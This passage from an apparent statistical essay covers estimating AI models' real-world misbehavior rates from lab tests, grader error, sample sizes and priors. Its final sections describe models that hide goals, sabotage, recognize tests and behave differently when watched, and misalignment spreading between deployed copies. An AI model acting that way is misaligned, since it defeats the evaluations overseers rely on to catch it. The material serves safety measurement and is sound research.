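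The same problem undermined a well-known medical result. In April 2020, researchers found coronavirus antibodies in 50 of 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, and estimated after adjustments that 2.5 to 4.2% of the county had been infected. But the antibody test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. Gelman and Carpenter reanalyzed the counts, allowing for uncertainty in the false positive rate, and got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate. They didn't adjust for differences between the sample and the county, but their reanalysis still shows that false positives could account for most or all of the positive tests.

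For AI misbehavior, a solution that takes less work is to have people reread the flagged outputs. In a million turns, the grader in the example would flag about 145, and a careful reader would find that about 45 were real. Dividing 45 by the grader's sensitivity gives 5.0 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 3.6 to 6.7. This interval is narrower than the developer would get from labeling a million harmless replies, and it requires only 145 readings. Tang and colleagues use a similar approach. A second pass by a language model rejected 46% of the episodes found in the first pass, without which the count would have been almost twice as high. Experts judged that 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes were real.

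However, the share of flags that are correct falls as misbehavior becomes rarer, so a developer has to read a new sample of flags for each category, setting and AI model.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the measured rate is below f. If the true rate in the example fell to 1 per 100,000, about one in three samples of 100,000 turns would give a negative rate. The formula is also unreliable when s is close to f, because it then divides by a number near zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the grader to do better than random guessing, which means that s must exceed f.

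A deployed grader can fail this requirement completely. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check reported no failures in 100 generated conversations, but people found 23 distinct defects. When the measured rate is zero and the sensitivity could also be zero, the correction can't set an upper limit on the true rate.

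In a set of 220 conversations, the language model doing the grading wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none counted as a failure because the final check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. An analyst could get a rate of 0% or 57% from the same conversations, depending on which output they counted. A developer needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the count, including any step between the grader's judgment and the final record.

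Another failure occurs when an analyst measures s and f on one AI model and uses them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having language models grade answers to exam questions. Youden's J, the difference between s and f, measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one comparison of two models, using the same s and f for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

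Fiedler recommends reporting J, and how much it differs between models, before trusting a corrected estimate. But a high J isn't enough when misbehavior is rare. In the example, J is 0.9, yet more than two-thirds of the field flags are false. Using lab error rates in the field is also risky, because a grader that works well on blatant failures in a test may miss subtler ones in long real sessions.

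In the hierarchical model, the analyst can put the errors into the count layers and doesn't need a separate correction:

x ∼ Binomial(n, s₁p + f₁(1 − p))

y ∼ Poisson(N × [s₂q + f₂(1 − q)])

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the lab and the field. The model estimates each s and f from counts in human-labeled samples, and priors keep all the rates between 0 and 1, so no estimate is negative. If people have checked the grader in several settings, its error rates can have their own distributions across settings, as transfer factors do.

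Those distributions are hard to estimate from a few checks. In the antibody study, Gelman and Carpenter had 13 datasets on false positives but only 3 on sensitivity. With a weak prior on how much sensitivity varied between studies, the upper limit for the infection rate was 16%. A stronger prior, which assumed the test worked about equally well everywhere, lowered it to 2.1%. A developer who has checked a grader in only two or three settings would have to make a similar assumption, and the upper limit on the field rate could depend more on that assumption than on the number of sessions graded.

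## How much deployment data the ratio needs

A developer can learn the transfer factor for a model already in use if that model has produced enough field events, but predicting the factor for the next model requires data from enough earlier models. A large company has plenty of traffic but releases only a few models a year, so prediction is much harder.

### The factor for one model in use

Suppose x of n lab trials fail and the developer finds y misbehaviors in N field turns. The estimated log factor is log(y/N) − log(x/n). The variance of about 1/y used earlier for the logarithm of a Poisson count follows because a small error e changes the logarithm by about e/y, and the count itself has a variance of about y. The same reasoning applies to the lab count when failures are a small share of trials. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

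variance of log factor ≈ 1/x + 1/y

With ample lab data, only 1/y matters. For a 95% interval that extends by a factor of F in each direction, 1.96 × √(1/y) must equal log F, which gives

y = (1.96 / log F)²

| 95% precision | Field events | Turns at 5 per 100,000 | Turns at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 | 160,000 | 80 million |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 24 | 480,000 | 240 million |
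| Within a factor of 1.2 | 116 | 2.3 million | 1.2 billion |

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure for test questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million answers, of which about 100 would be failures.

The GPT-5.4 sample was large enough for most categories. Its roughly 270 hateful replies are enough to estimate the deployment rate within a factor of about 1.13, and its 32 extremist replies within a factor of 1.4. In the smaller GPT-5.2 sample, the self-harm rate of 5 per 100,000 would correspond to about 10 flagged replies, enough to estimate the rate only within a factor of 1.9, so part of the change in the self-harm ratio between models is probably noise.

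Small lab samples also limit precision. With 57 failures in 1,000 lab trials, the factor can't be estimated more precisely than about 1.3-fold, however much traffic the developer grades. Reaching 1.5-fold would take about 38 field events instead of the 24 needed when lab data are ample. New prompts help more than repeated runs of the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. In that example, even endless repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

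The table also slightly understates the uncertainty for small counts. For 8 events, the exact 95% interval for the expected count runs from 3.5 to 15.8, so the estimated rate could be 2.3 times the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. When misbehavior is rare, the number of events matters more than the number of turns, so 8 events in 160,000 turns is still a small sample.

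The developer also can't choose how many events a sample will contain. At a rate of 5 events per 100,000 turns, a sample of 160,000 turns has 8 events on average, but about one such sample in ten has 4 or fewer. For a 90% chance of at least 8 events, the developer needs about 235,000 turns, which would contain about 12 events on average.

Discovering an unknown behavior requires even more expected cases. In the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least 10 times, but they set the detection threshold at a rate that would produce 20 cases on average. They allowed for up to 10 new behaviors and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each could have only a 1-in-200 chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With 700,000 turns, the threshold was about 3 per 100,000. With 200,000 turns, it would have been 10 per 100,000.

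### Zero field events

If N deployment turns contain no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, as it was for simulated replies, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or 5%. For a behavior that occurs once in 10 million turns, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain no cases 93% of the time. The upper limit would then be 4.3 per million, 43 times the true rate. With a lab rate of 6%, that limit would show that the transfer factor is below about 1/14,000, but not how far below.

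Adding half a misbehavior has the same weakness with deployment counts as with lab counts, because the estimate depends on the sample size. The full posterior under the same prior shows how little the developer knows about the rate. For zero misbehaviors in 100,000 turns, its 95% interval runs from 0.0005 to 2.5 per 100,000.

Leaving out categories with no events makes the average factor too high. If ten categories each had a true rate of 1 per 100,000 turns, and the sample contained 100,000 turns, nearly four of the ten would have no events by chance. The others would have an average measured rate of 1.6 per 100,000, so an analyst who used only those would overestimate the typical factor by almost 60%.

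The hierarchical model avoids this error by keeping the zeros in its exact Poisson layer. How much a zero changes the estimate depends on the exposure. If the lab forecast is 6 per 100,000 turns, a zero in 5,000 turns has a 74% probability, so it should hardly change the forecast. A zero in 100,000 turns would have a probability of only 0.25% and would lower the estimate sharply.

### Clustering by user

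The event counts in the table assume that misbehaviors occur independently. Miller shows that in evaluations this assumption can make standard errors much too small. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, several questions share each passage. A standard error that allows for this was 3.05 times the usual one, so the benchmark was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. For MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the adjusted standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. Miller studied test questions, but turns from the same user in deployment could be correlated in the same way.

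If c is the number of misbehaviors from each user who has any, clustering multiplies the number of events needed by

mean of c² / mean of c

Suppose 90% of these users have one misbehavior and 10% have ten. The mean of c is 1.9 and the mean of c² is 10.9, so the multiplier is 5.7. Precision within a factor of 1.5 would then take about 138 events instead of 24, or 2.8 million turns instead of 480,000.

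This calculation applies when the developer grades every turn from the users in the sample. A random 1% of all turns would rarely include two misbehaviors from the same user's conversations, and the multiplier would fall to 1 + 0.01 × (5.7 − 1), or about 1.05. Clustering is therefore a minor problem for a small random fraction of ChatGPT traffic, but a serious one for collections of complete coding sessions from a few hundred volunteers, such as the one in which a single user accounted for 41 of about 95 severe cases.

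Taking one turn from each user also breaks up clusters, but it gives the average rate across users instead of the rate per turn, because someone who sends one message a month counts as much as someone who sends a hundred a day. To recover the rate per turn, the analyst would have to weight each sampled turn by its user's total number of turns.

### Drift over time

A larger sample from the same two weeks doesn't show how the rate will change in the third. If a category's weekly rates vary around a long-run average, the variance of the estimated log rate is roughly

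1 / events + (weekly spread)² / weeks

Suppose the weekly spread is 0.3 on the log scale and each week's deviation is independent of the others. Even with unlimited traffic, two weeks of data would then measure the long-run rate only to within a factor of about 1.5, and twelve weeks to within a factor of 1.2.

In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5's sample spans 14 weeks and would contain about 23 hateful replies, while GPT-5.4's spans two weeks and contains more than ten times as many. With a weekly spread of 0.3, either sample would give the long-run rate of hate to within a factor of about 1.5, because GPT-5's longer period makes up for its smaller count.

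Rates on nearby days also tend to resemble each other. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They give a formula for the extra variance in a seven-day average:

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/7) × r(k), summed over gaps of k = 1 to 6 days

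Here r(k) is the correlation between estimates k days apart. If r(1) is 0.5 and the correlation halves with each extra day, the variance is 2.4 times as large as it would be for independent days, so a week of data is worth about three independent days. At Pinterest, changes in topics and labeling quality often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does. Labeling more items doesn't reduce the variation from either source, or lower the lowest rate that can be measured given false alarms.

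A developer with a fixed grading budget should therefore spread it over as many weeks as possible. The exception is the first days after release, when an early estimate may matter more than a precise one.

### The factor for the next model

Even a perfectly measured factor for one model leaves the next model's factor uncertain. Suppose J earlier models each supply y field events in a category, with ample lab data for all of them. A forecast of the next model's log factor from their average has a variance of about

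τ² + τ²/J + 1/(J × y)

The first term is the new model's own deviation from the average, which cannot be estimated from earlier data. The second is the error from averaging only J models, and the last is the sampling noise in their deployment event counts. More traffic shrinks only the last term. With a τ of 0.6 and one earlier model with 8 events, the 95% range for the new model's factor is 6.1-fold in each direction. Unlimited traffic from that earlier model would reduce it only to 5.3-fold, while four earlier models with 8 events each would reduce it to 3.9-fold.

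The last term depends only on the total number of events, J × y. If a developer can grade enough turns to find 60 events, that term is the same whether the events come from one model or six. But the middle term is six times smaller with six models, so spreading the same grading effort over more models is better when the developer has the choice. Grading a sample from a model before retiring it takes little effort and adds a pair that would be hard to obtain later.

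These ranges assume that the analyst knows τ, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it from s, the observed standard deviation of the J log factors. If the factors follow a normal distribution and the counts behind them are large, (J − 1) × s²/τ² follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. With four pairs, that quantity lies between 0.216 and 9.35 with 95% probability. The 95% confidence interval for τ therefore runs from √(3/9.35) to √(3/0.216) times s, or 0.57 to 3.7 times s.

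The last column of the table gives the resulting range for the next factor when the observed spread is 0.6, which is close to the spread for a familiar category in the four GPT-5 models. The column uses the t-distribution formula of Higgins and colleagues.

| Independent pairs | True spread, relative to observed | 95% range for the next factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 times | 18-fold |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 4.3-fold |
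| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | 3.6-fold |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 times | 3.4-fold |
| Spread known exactly | 1 | 3.2-fold |

Going from four pairs of evaluation and deployment rates to ten improves the forecast far more than going from ten to fifty. But independent pairs have to come from separate AI models, and OpenAI took seven months to release the four in the ChatGPT study. At that pace, a series of twenty would take more than three and a half years, and the oldest factors might no longer be relevant by the end. Including models from several companies would be faster, but their tests, graders and users differ, so the analyst would need to add a company term to the hierarchical model.

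Small field counts also inflate the observed spread. With 8 events per pair, sampling noise adds 1/8, or 0.125, to the variance of the log factors. That is modest compared with a τ² of 0.36, but if the true τ were 0.35, half of the observed variance would be noise. The Poisson layer in the hierarchical model accounts for this noise, but the estimate of τ becomes less certain. Around 10 to 25 events per pair is a reasonable target, because beyond that the noise is small compared with any spread seen so far.

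### More traffic, categories or models

The three spreads estimated earlier from Challenging Prompts (0.95 between categories, 0.35 between AI models and 0.53 for the remainder) allow a more direct comparison between adding traffic and adding models. If those spreads were exact, a developer with three earlier models and 8 field events per model in each category would have a 4.4-fold 95% range for the next model's factor in a familiar category. Ten times the traffic would narrow the range to 4.2-fold, and three more models would instead narrow it to 4.0-fold. Unlimited traffic and models would give the 3.5-fold range calculated earlier.

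None of these gains is large, because most of the uncertainty comes from the new model's own deviation. The stronger reason to add models is that the spread between them is estimated roughly, from only four models, and adding categories wouldn't increase that number.

Data on more categories mainly helps to forecast a kind of misbehavior that nobody has counted before, because it shows how widely categories differ. Common categories can also provide early evidence of a shift across all of a model's categories, because they produce deployment counts within days, while rare categories may take months.

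Once the new model is in use, its own traffic soon becomes the best evidence of its misbehavior rate. With a τ of 0.6, a forecast is at most as informative as 1/0.36, or about 2.8, field events. If the behavior occurs 5 times per 100,000 turns, the developer would expect to see that many events after about 56,000 turns. If it occurs once in 10 million turns, that would take 28 million turns. The transfer factor is therefore most useful before release, and for behavior so rare that field counts stay near zero long afterwards.

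### Sampling risky traffic more heavily

When events are too rare to appear reliably in a random sample, a developer can grade suspicious turns more often than others and then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension of deployment simulation, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

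Pinterest already does something similar for its content. A safety model gives each item a risk score, and the chance of drawing an item rises with its score and its number of views. Pinterest weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so over-sampling risky items doesn't bias the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report finding 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as with sampling by views alone. The score affects only which items get labeled, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but not wrong on average. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the confidence interval was 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3%.

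A hypothetical example with two groups of turns shows how much precision this can add. The true misbehavior rate is 1 per million turns. A lightweight classifier marks 1% of turns as risky, and those turns contain 80% of the misbehavior. The developer has the budget to grade a million turns.

| Turns graded | Expected events | Variance, relative to a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 | 1 |
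| 500,000 risky, 500,000 other | 40 | 0.41 |
| 167,000 risky, 833,000 other (best split) | 13 | 0.29 |

Finding forty times as many events reduces the variance by a factor of only 2.4. Nearly all of those events are in the risky group, so the developer can measure that group's 80% of the misbehavior well. The other 20% is scattered among turns that the developer mostly doesn't grade. In most samples, it would find no misbehavior there and estimate 0.8 per million. The best split finds fewer events but gives a more precise total. A classifier that caught 95% of the misbehavior would allow a tenfold reduction in variance, so the misbehavior that the current classifier misses limits the method more than the number of events does.

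Rare events outside the risky group also have a very large weight in the estimate. With an even split, each one adds 2 per million, so a single false alarm would more than triple the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues found a similar limit in their simulations. Using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. They recommend emphasizing risk only as much as needed to find enough violations.

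### Finding rare failures in the lab

Similar methods can measure rare failures in tests. They use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes failure more common and then multiplies each failure by a correction:

corrected weight = probability under the original distribution / probability under the new one

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would produce a particular token when the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal outputs and extending it into the tail.

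The number of answers needed can fall sharply when failures are concentrated in a few inputs. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. For one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model, involved the same fraction, 2/7. Learning which values cause failure reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* steers the model's internal activations, rather than changing the prompts, to make harmful replies more likely. It then reweights the samples to correct for the steering, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. The paper also shows that a precise estimate for one prompt may reveal little about how often users get harmful replies. Rewording a harmful question, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, raised the chance that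 Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that requires access only to a model's replies. It selects the most severe responses from an initial set (the top tenth, for example), generates more prompts like the ones that produced them, and repeats. The estimated probability of the target behavior is the product of the shares kept at each step and the share of final responses that meet the target. If three steps each keep a tenth and half of the final responses meet the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long replies.

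Such methods can also fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that searches for rare inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero, while one alternative tends to overestimate. The paper proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In its experiments on small models, the best method depended on that choice.

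These methods could give the hierarchical model an estimated rate in place of a lab count of zero, for instance on an extremism test that every model passes. They can't replace the field count, because the correction requires the probability of each prompt under the original distribution, and nobody can write down that distribution for future users. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from the geometry of another model's token embeddings and say readers should treat the results "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Pinterest avoids this problem by sampling from its own logs, where it controls each item's chance of selection.

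### Extrapolating from small samples

Extrapolation can estimate the risk from the worst queries without observing a single failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the Anthropic research mentioned at the start, measure the probability p that each test query produces the behavior. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

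log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives the score that, for example, one query in a million would exceed. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the line might put the score at −1.5 (a probability of 1.1%) for one query in 100 and at −1.0 (6.6%) for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so one query in 100,000 would reach a score of 0, a probability of 37%. A developer could forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behavior more than a third of the time, although few of the 1,000 tested queries produced it.

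Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests, the forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

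But they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they don't study what happens when the distribution changes. Under that assumption, the average misbehavior rate is the same in both settings, so the transfer factor is one by definition and the extrapolation can't estimate it.

Later work suggests that the method can fail even without such a change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) write in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that an accurate forecast requires the line to stay straight far beyond the tested queries and the test to include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. They applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts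 to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

A rare type of prompt can cause this error. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment with 10 billion will contain about 100. The highest scores in the test would come from other kinds of prompt and might not reveal the rare type. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but by a median factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts.

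A developer could combine extrapolation with deployment simulation, so that the tested prompts at least come from recent traffic. The hierarchical model would still need a factor for the remaining differences between the simulation and real use. The developer would have to estimate that factor from behaviors common enough to count and assume that much rarer ones transfer in the same way. For a behavior that occurs once in 10 million turns, even a rough check of that assumption would take the 80 million turns in the first table.

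## How much the answer depends on the assumed link

In the base example, a new AI model fails 60 of 1,000 lab trials, and the typical transfer factor estimated from earlier pairs is 1/1,000, so the forecast is 6 misbehaviors per 100,000 turns. The table gives the chance that the true deployment rate exceeds 1 in 10,000, both before release and after 3 misbehaviors in 100,000 real turns, for three values of τ, the spread of the log factors.

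| τ | Before field data | After 3 in 100,000, normal approximation | After 3 in 100,000, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 31% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

Before release, the choice of τ can move the answer from 6% to 40%. After only three events, the choice hardly matters. The answer is then about 0.3%, which an analyst would also get by ignoring the lab data and using a flat prior on the log rate. The normal approximation shows the same pattern but overstates the remaining risk by a factor of four to six.

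Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) say in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* that overestimating the spread is often less harmful than underestimating it, since it makes the analyst borrow less information. This holds here only because the forecast is below the threshold. If the typical factor were 1/300, the forecast would be 20 per 100,000, which is above the threshold. Raising τ from 0.3 to 2 would then lower the chance of exceeding the threshold from 98% to 63%, so an analyst who picked a large τ to be cautious would make the model look safer.

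### When field data can't settle the question

Now suppose the behavior is 1,000 times rarer. The lab result is the same, but the typical factor is 1/1,000,000 and the developer worries about a rate above 1 in 10 million. The chances before release are the same as in the base example. The next table shows how they change if the developer grades real turns and finds no misbehavior.

| Turns graded, no misbehavior | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
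|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 31% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 30% | 38% |
| 1 million | 6% | 27% | 30% |
| 10 million | 3% | 11% | 8% |

Even after a million turns with no misbehavior, a larger sample than OpenAI's for GPT-5.4, the answer still differs fivefold between the smallest and largest τ. At the threshold rate, a million turns would have only about a one in ten chance of containing any misbehavior, so finding none is weak evidence that the true rate is below the threshold. The developer would need about 100 million turns to learn as much as it did from 100,000 turns in the base example.

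### Changing the other assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption of the base example and keeps τ at 1.

| Assumption | Before field data | After 3 in 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | 31% | 0.3% |
| Typical factor 1/3,000 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Typical factor 1/300 | 75% | 1.3% |
| Slope 0.5, earlier lab rates near 20% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Slope 0, earlier lab rates near 20% | 76% | 1.3% |
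| t-distribution, 4 degrees of freedom | 26% | 0.3% |

The center of the factor matters most. A threefold error is quite possible when the center is estimated from a few earlier AI models, and before release that error matters more than whether τ is 0.3 or 2.

The slope matters only if the new model's lab rate is far from those of earlier models. The earlier models failed about 20% of trials, and the new one fails 6%. A slope of 1 lowers the forecast in proportion to that improvement, a slope of 0.5 forecasts 11 misbehaviors per 100,000, and a slope of 0 forecasts 20. If the earlier models had failed only 2% of trials, a slope of 0.5 would instead lower the chance to 15%. The published hate rates gave a slope of about 0.16, so a sharp improvement in a lab score may not bring a proportional improvement in deployment.

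Heavy tails have little effect near the center. A t-distribution with the same variance puts more factors close to the typical one and more very far from it, so it lowers the chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000 but raises the chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 from 0.3% to 0.8%. The choice of tail therefore matters mainly to a developer who worries about a very large miss.

Changing one assumption at a time also misses the worst combination. With a typical factor of 1/300 and a τ of 0.3, the chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000 is still 44% after the three events, although either change alone leaves it at 1.3% or less. A small τ keeps the hierarchical model's estimate close to the assumed center, so if that center is wrong, the field data take much longer to correct the estimate.

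An analyst can make this mistake without noticing by choosing which categories to pool. For example, a new category might have the same 6% lab rate and no field history. The factors on Challenging Prompts averaged about 1/930 for violence and self-harm, about 1/90 for sexual content and violent wrongdoing, and about 1/310 over all seven categories with complete data. The next table uses a spread of 1.14 for the full set and 0.64 for each narrower group, as if the analyst were sure that the new category belonged in that group.

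| Categories pooled | Forecast per 100,000 | Chance above 1 in 10,000, before | After 3 in 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and self-harm | 6 | 25% | 0.4% |
| All seven | 19 | 71% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content and violent wrongdoing | 67 | over 99% | 21% |

The full set gives a forecast that is less precise but more tolerant of error. A narrow group is better only if the analyst has a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on the factors themselves, such as a shared source of prompts.

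### Priors on the spread

In practice the analyst doesn't know τ and gives it a prior. Before release, the chance of exceeding the threshold in the base example is 11% under a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, 21% under a half-normal prior with scale 1, and 27% under a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1. After the three events, the chance is 0.2% or 0.3% under each of these priors.

With data from only a few earlier AI models, the prior still has a lot of influence. The table shows the results of combining different priors with the four GPT-5 models' average factors on Challenging Prompts. The calculations treat the remainder of 0.53 and the category averages as exact. The last column gives the chance that the next model's factor in a familiar category will be more than ten times too high or too low.

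| Prior on the spread between AI models | Median | 95% upper limit | Chance of a tenfold miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 1.4% |
| Flat | 0.52 | 2.1 | 4.5% |

Gelman advises against a flat prior when there are few groups, and the long upper tail here, with only four models, shows why. But the half-normal prior with scale 0.1 that Luettgau and colleagues used is much worse here than a flat one, because it nearly rules out a tenfold miss when the evidence is only four models from one company.

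Röver and colleagues calculate that, before any data arrive, a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 gives a 95% range of about 24,000-fold in each direction for a new effect, compared with about 9-fold for a half-normal prior with the same scale. Data from four AI models are enough to remove most of that difference. In their experience, small differences in a prior's shape matter little compared with the range in which it puts most of its probability, and the table is consistent with that. Gelman treats such priors as provisional. He argues that if the posterior makes no sense, the analyst has outside knowledge that the prior left out and should revise the prior. That is reasonable advice for exploring data, but a developer who revises the prior after seeing an unwelcome forecast could end up with almost any answer.

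### Misbehavior that a model hides

Every calculation so far has assumed that the analyst can learn something about one category's factor from another's. The strongest objection to pooling is that this assumption fails for the most dangerous misbehavior. A model produces a hateful reply because it handles a prompt badly, whereas a model that secretly pursued its own goals would misbehave only where it expected nobody to check. Its rate of such misbehavior would be zero in the lab but not in the field, and the analyst could learn nothing about the ratio between the two from counting thousands of hateful replies.

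An analyst knows beforehand that hidden misbehavior should have a higher transfer factor than hate, so the two aren't exchangeable in the strict sense. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives a similar example of a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule. Doctors expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumors have that molecule, so those patients aren't exchangeable with the others. The guidance suggests adding a covariate in such cases, but there are no matched counts for hidden misbehavior from which to estimate the covariate's effect.

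Suppose a model shows no sabotage in 1,000 lab trials, and the analyst pools sabotage with common categories such as rudeness, which have a typical factor of 1/1,000 and a τ of 1. With the half-a-failure prior on the lab rate, the estimated chance that the model sabotages more than 1 in 10,000 real tasks is about 1 in 66,000. This confidence comes from the assumption that sabotage transfers from tests to real use in the same way as rudeness, not from the data.

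The LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and was "Uncertain" whether it agreed with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. METR was concerned that artificial honeypots reveal less when a model can recognize them. The post also says that an examination of Claude Mythos's internals showed the model recognizing tests and adjusting its behavior, with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

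Exchangeability can also fail without hidden motives. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could enter deployment with mostly good motives and acquire bad ones there. An unusually ambitious real task might trigger bad motives in one copy of the model, which could spread them to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. The post cites as a precedent the period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. Even entirely accurate tests before release could miss this, because the triggering inputs would occur only in deployment.

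Spread of this kind would also undermine the field count, because the Poisson layer assumes a steady rate. If one case makes others more likely, the rate could be near zero for weeks and then jump. A Redwood Research post makes a similar criticism of reasoning from past deployments. A clean record is fair evidence if the next deployment resembles the last few, but growing capability is what would make the spread possible. In the hierarchical model, that would be a trend across AI models, which a normal distribution fitted to the weaker models would miss. The post considers such spread quite unlikely in the models of its time, though, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

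The objection holds for sabotage, but it matters little for forecasts of hate or harassment, where developers can count events in both evaluations and deployment and check the factor that links them. Intermediate cases such as lying about tools are harder, because the lying can be a careless habit or a deliberate deception, and an analyst has to decide which it is before pooling.

### Separate groups, mixtures and bounds

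An analyst who accepts the objection can estimate hidden misbehavior separately. With no events to learn from, the estimate is just the prior. Suppose the prior for the field rate has a median of 1 in a million and a log standard deviation of 3, which puts 95% of the probability between about 1 in 360 million and 1 in 2,800. The chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is then 6%. This approach avoids false confidence, but it makes no use of the 1,000 lab trials.

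A compromise is to assign some probability to the category being unrelated to the rest. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) describes a version from cancer trials that test one drug on several diseases. With a chosen probability, each disease belongs to a common hierarchical model, and otherwise the statistician analyzes it alone. If the analyst assigns a 10% probability to sabotage being unrelated, the chance that its rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is 0.6%. That is about 400 times the pooled answer, and almost all of it comes from the unrelated case, which contributes 10% of the 6% above. According to the paper, there is often little or no information for choosing this probability before a trial. For sabotage there is none, so the analyst's choice largely determines the answer.

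The width of the unrelated component matters as much as its weight. In the base example, suppose the developer gives the pooled component 90% probability, then finds 60 misbehaviors in 100,000 turns, ten times the forecast. If the unrelated component has the same center and a log standard deviation of 3, the pooled component's probability drops to 73%. With a log standard deviation of 100, it rises to 99%, even though the pooled forecast was badly wrong. This happens because the wider component spreads its probability over such a large range that it gives the observed count even less probability than the pooled component does.

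Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, warn against very vague components for this reason, and found that the component's location can also strongly affect the errors. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, agree about the danger but show that a wide component works well if the statistician lowers the pooled component's weight to match. In the example, a standard deviation of 100 with a pooled weight of about 27% gives the same result as a standard deviation of 3 with a weight of 90%. Readers therefore can't tell how skeptical a prior is from the weight alone.

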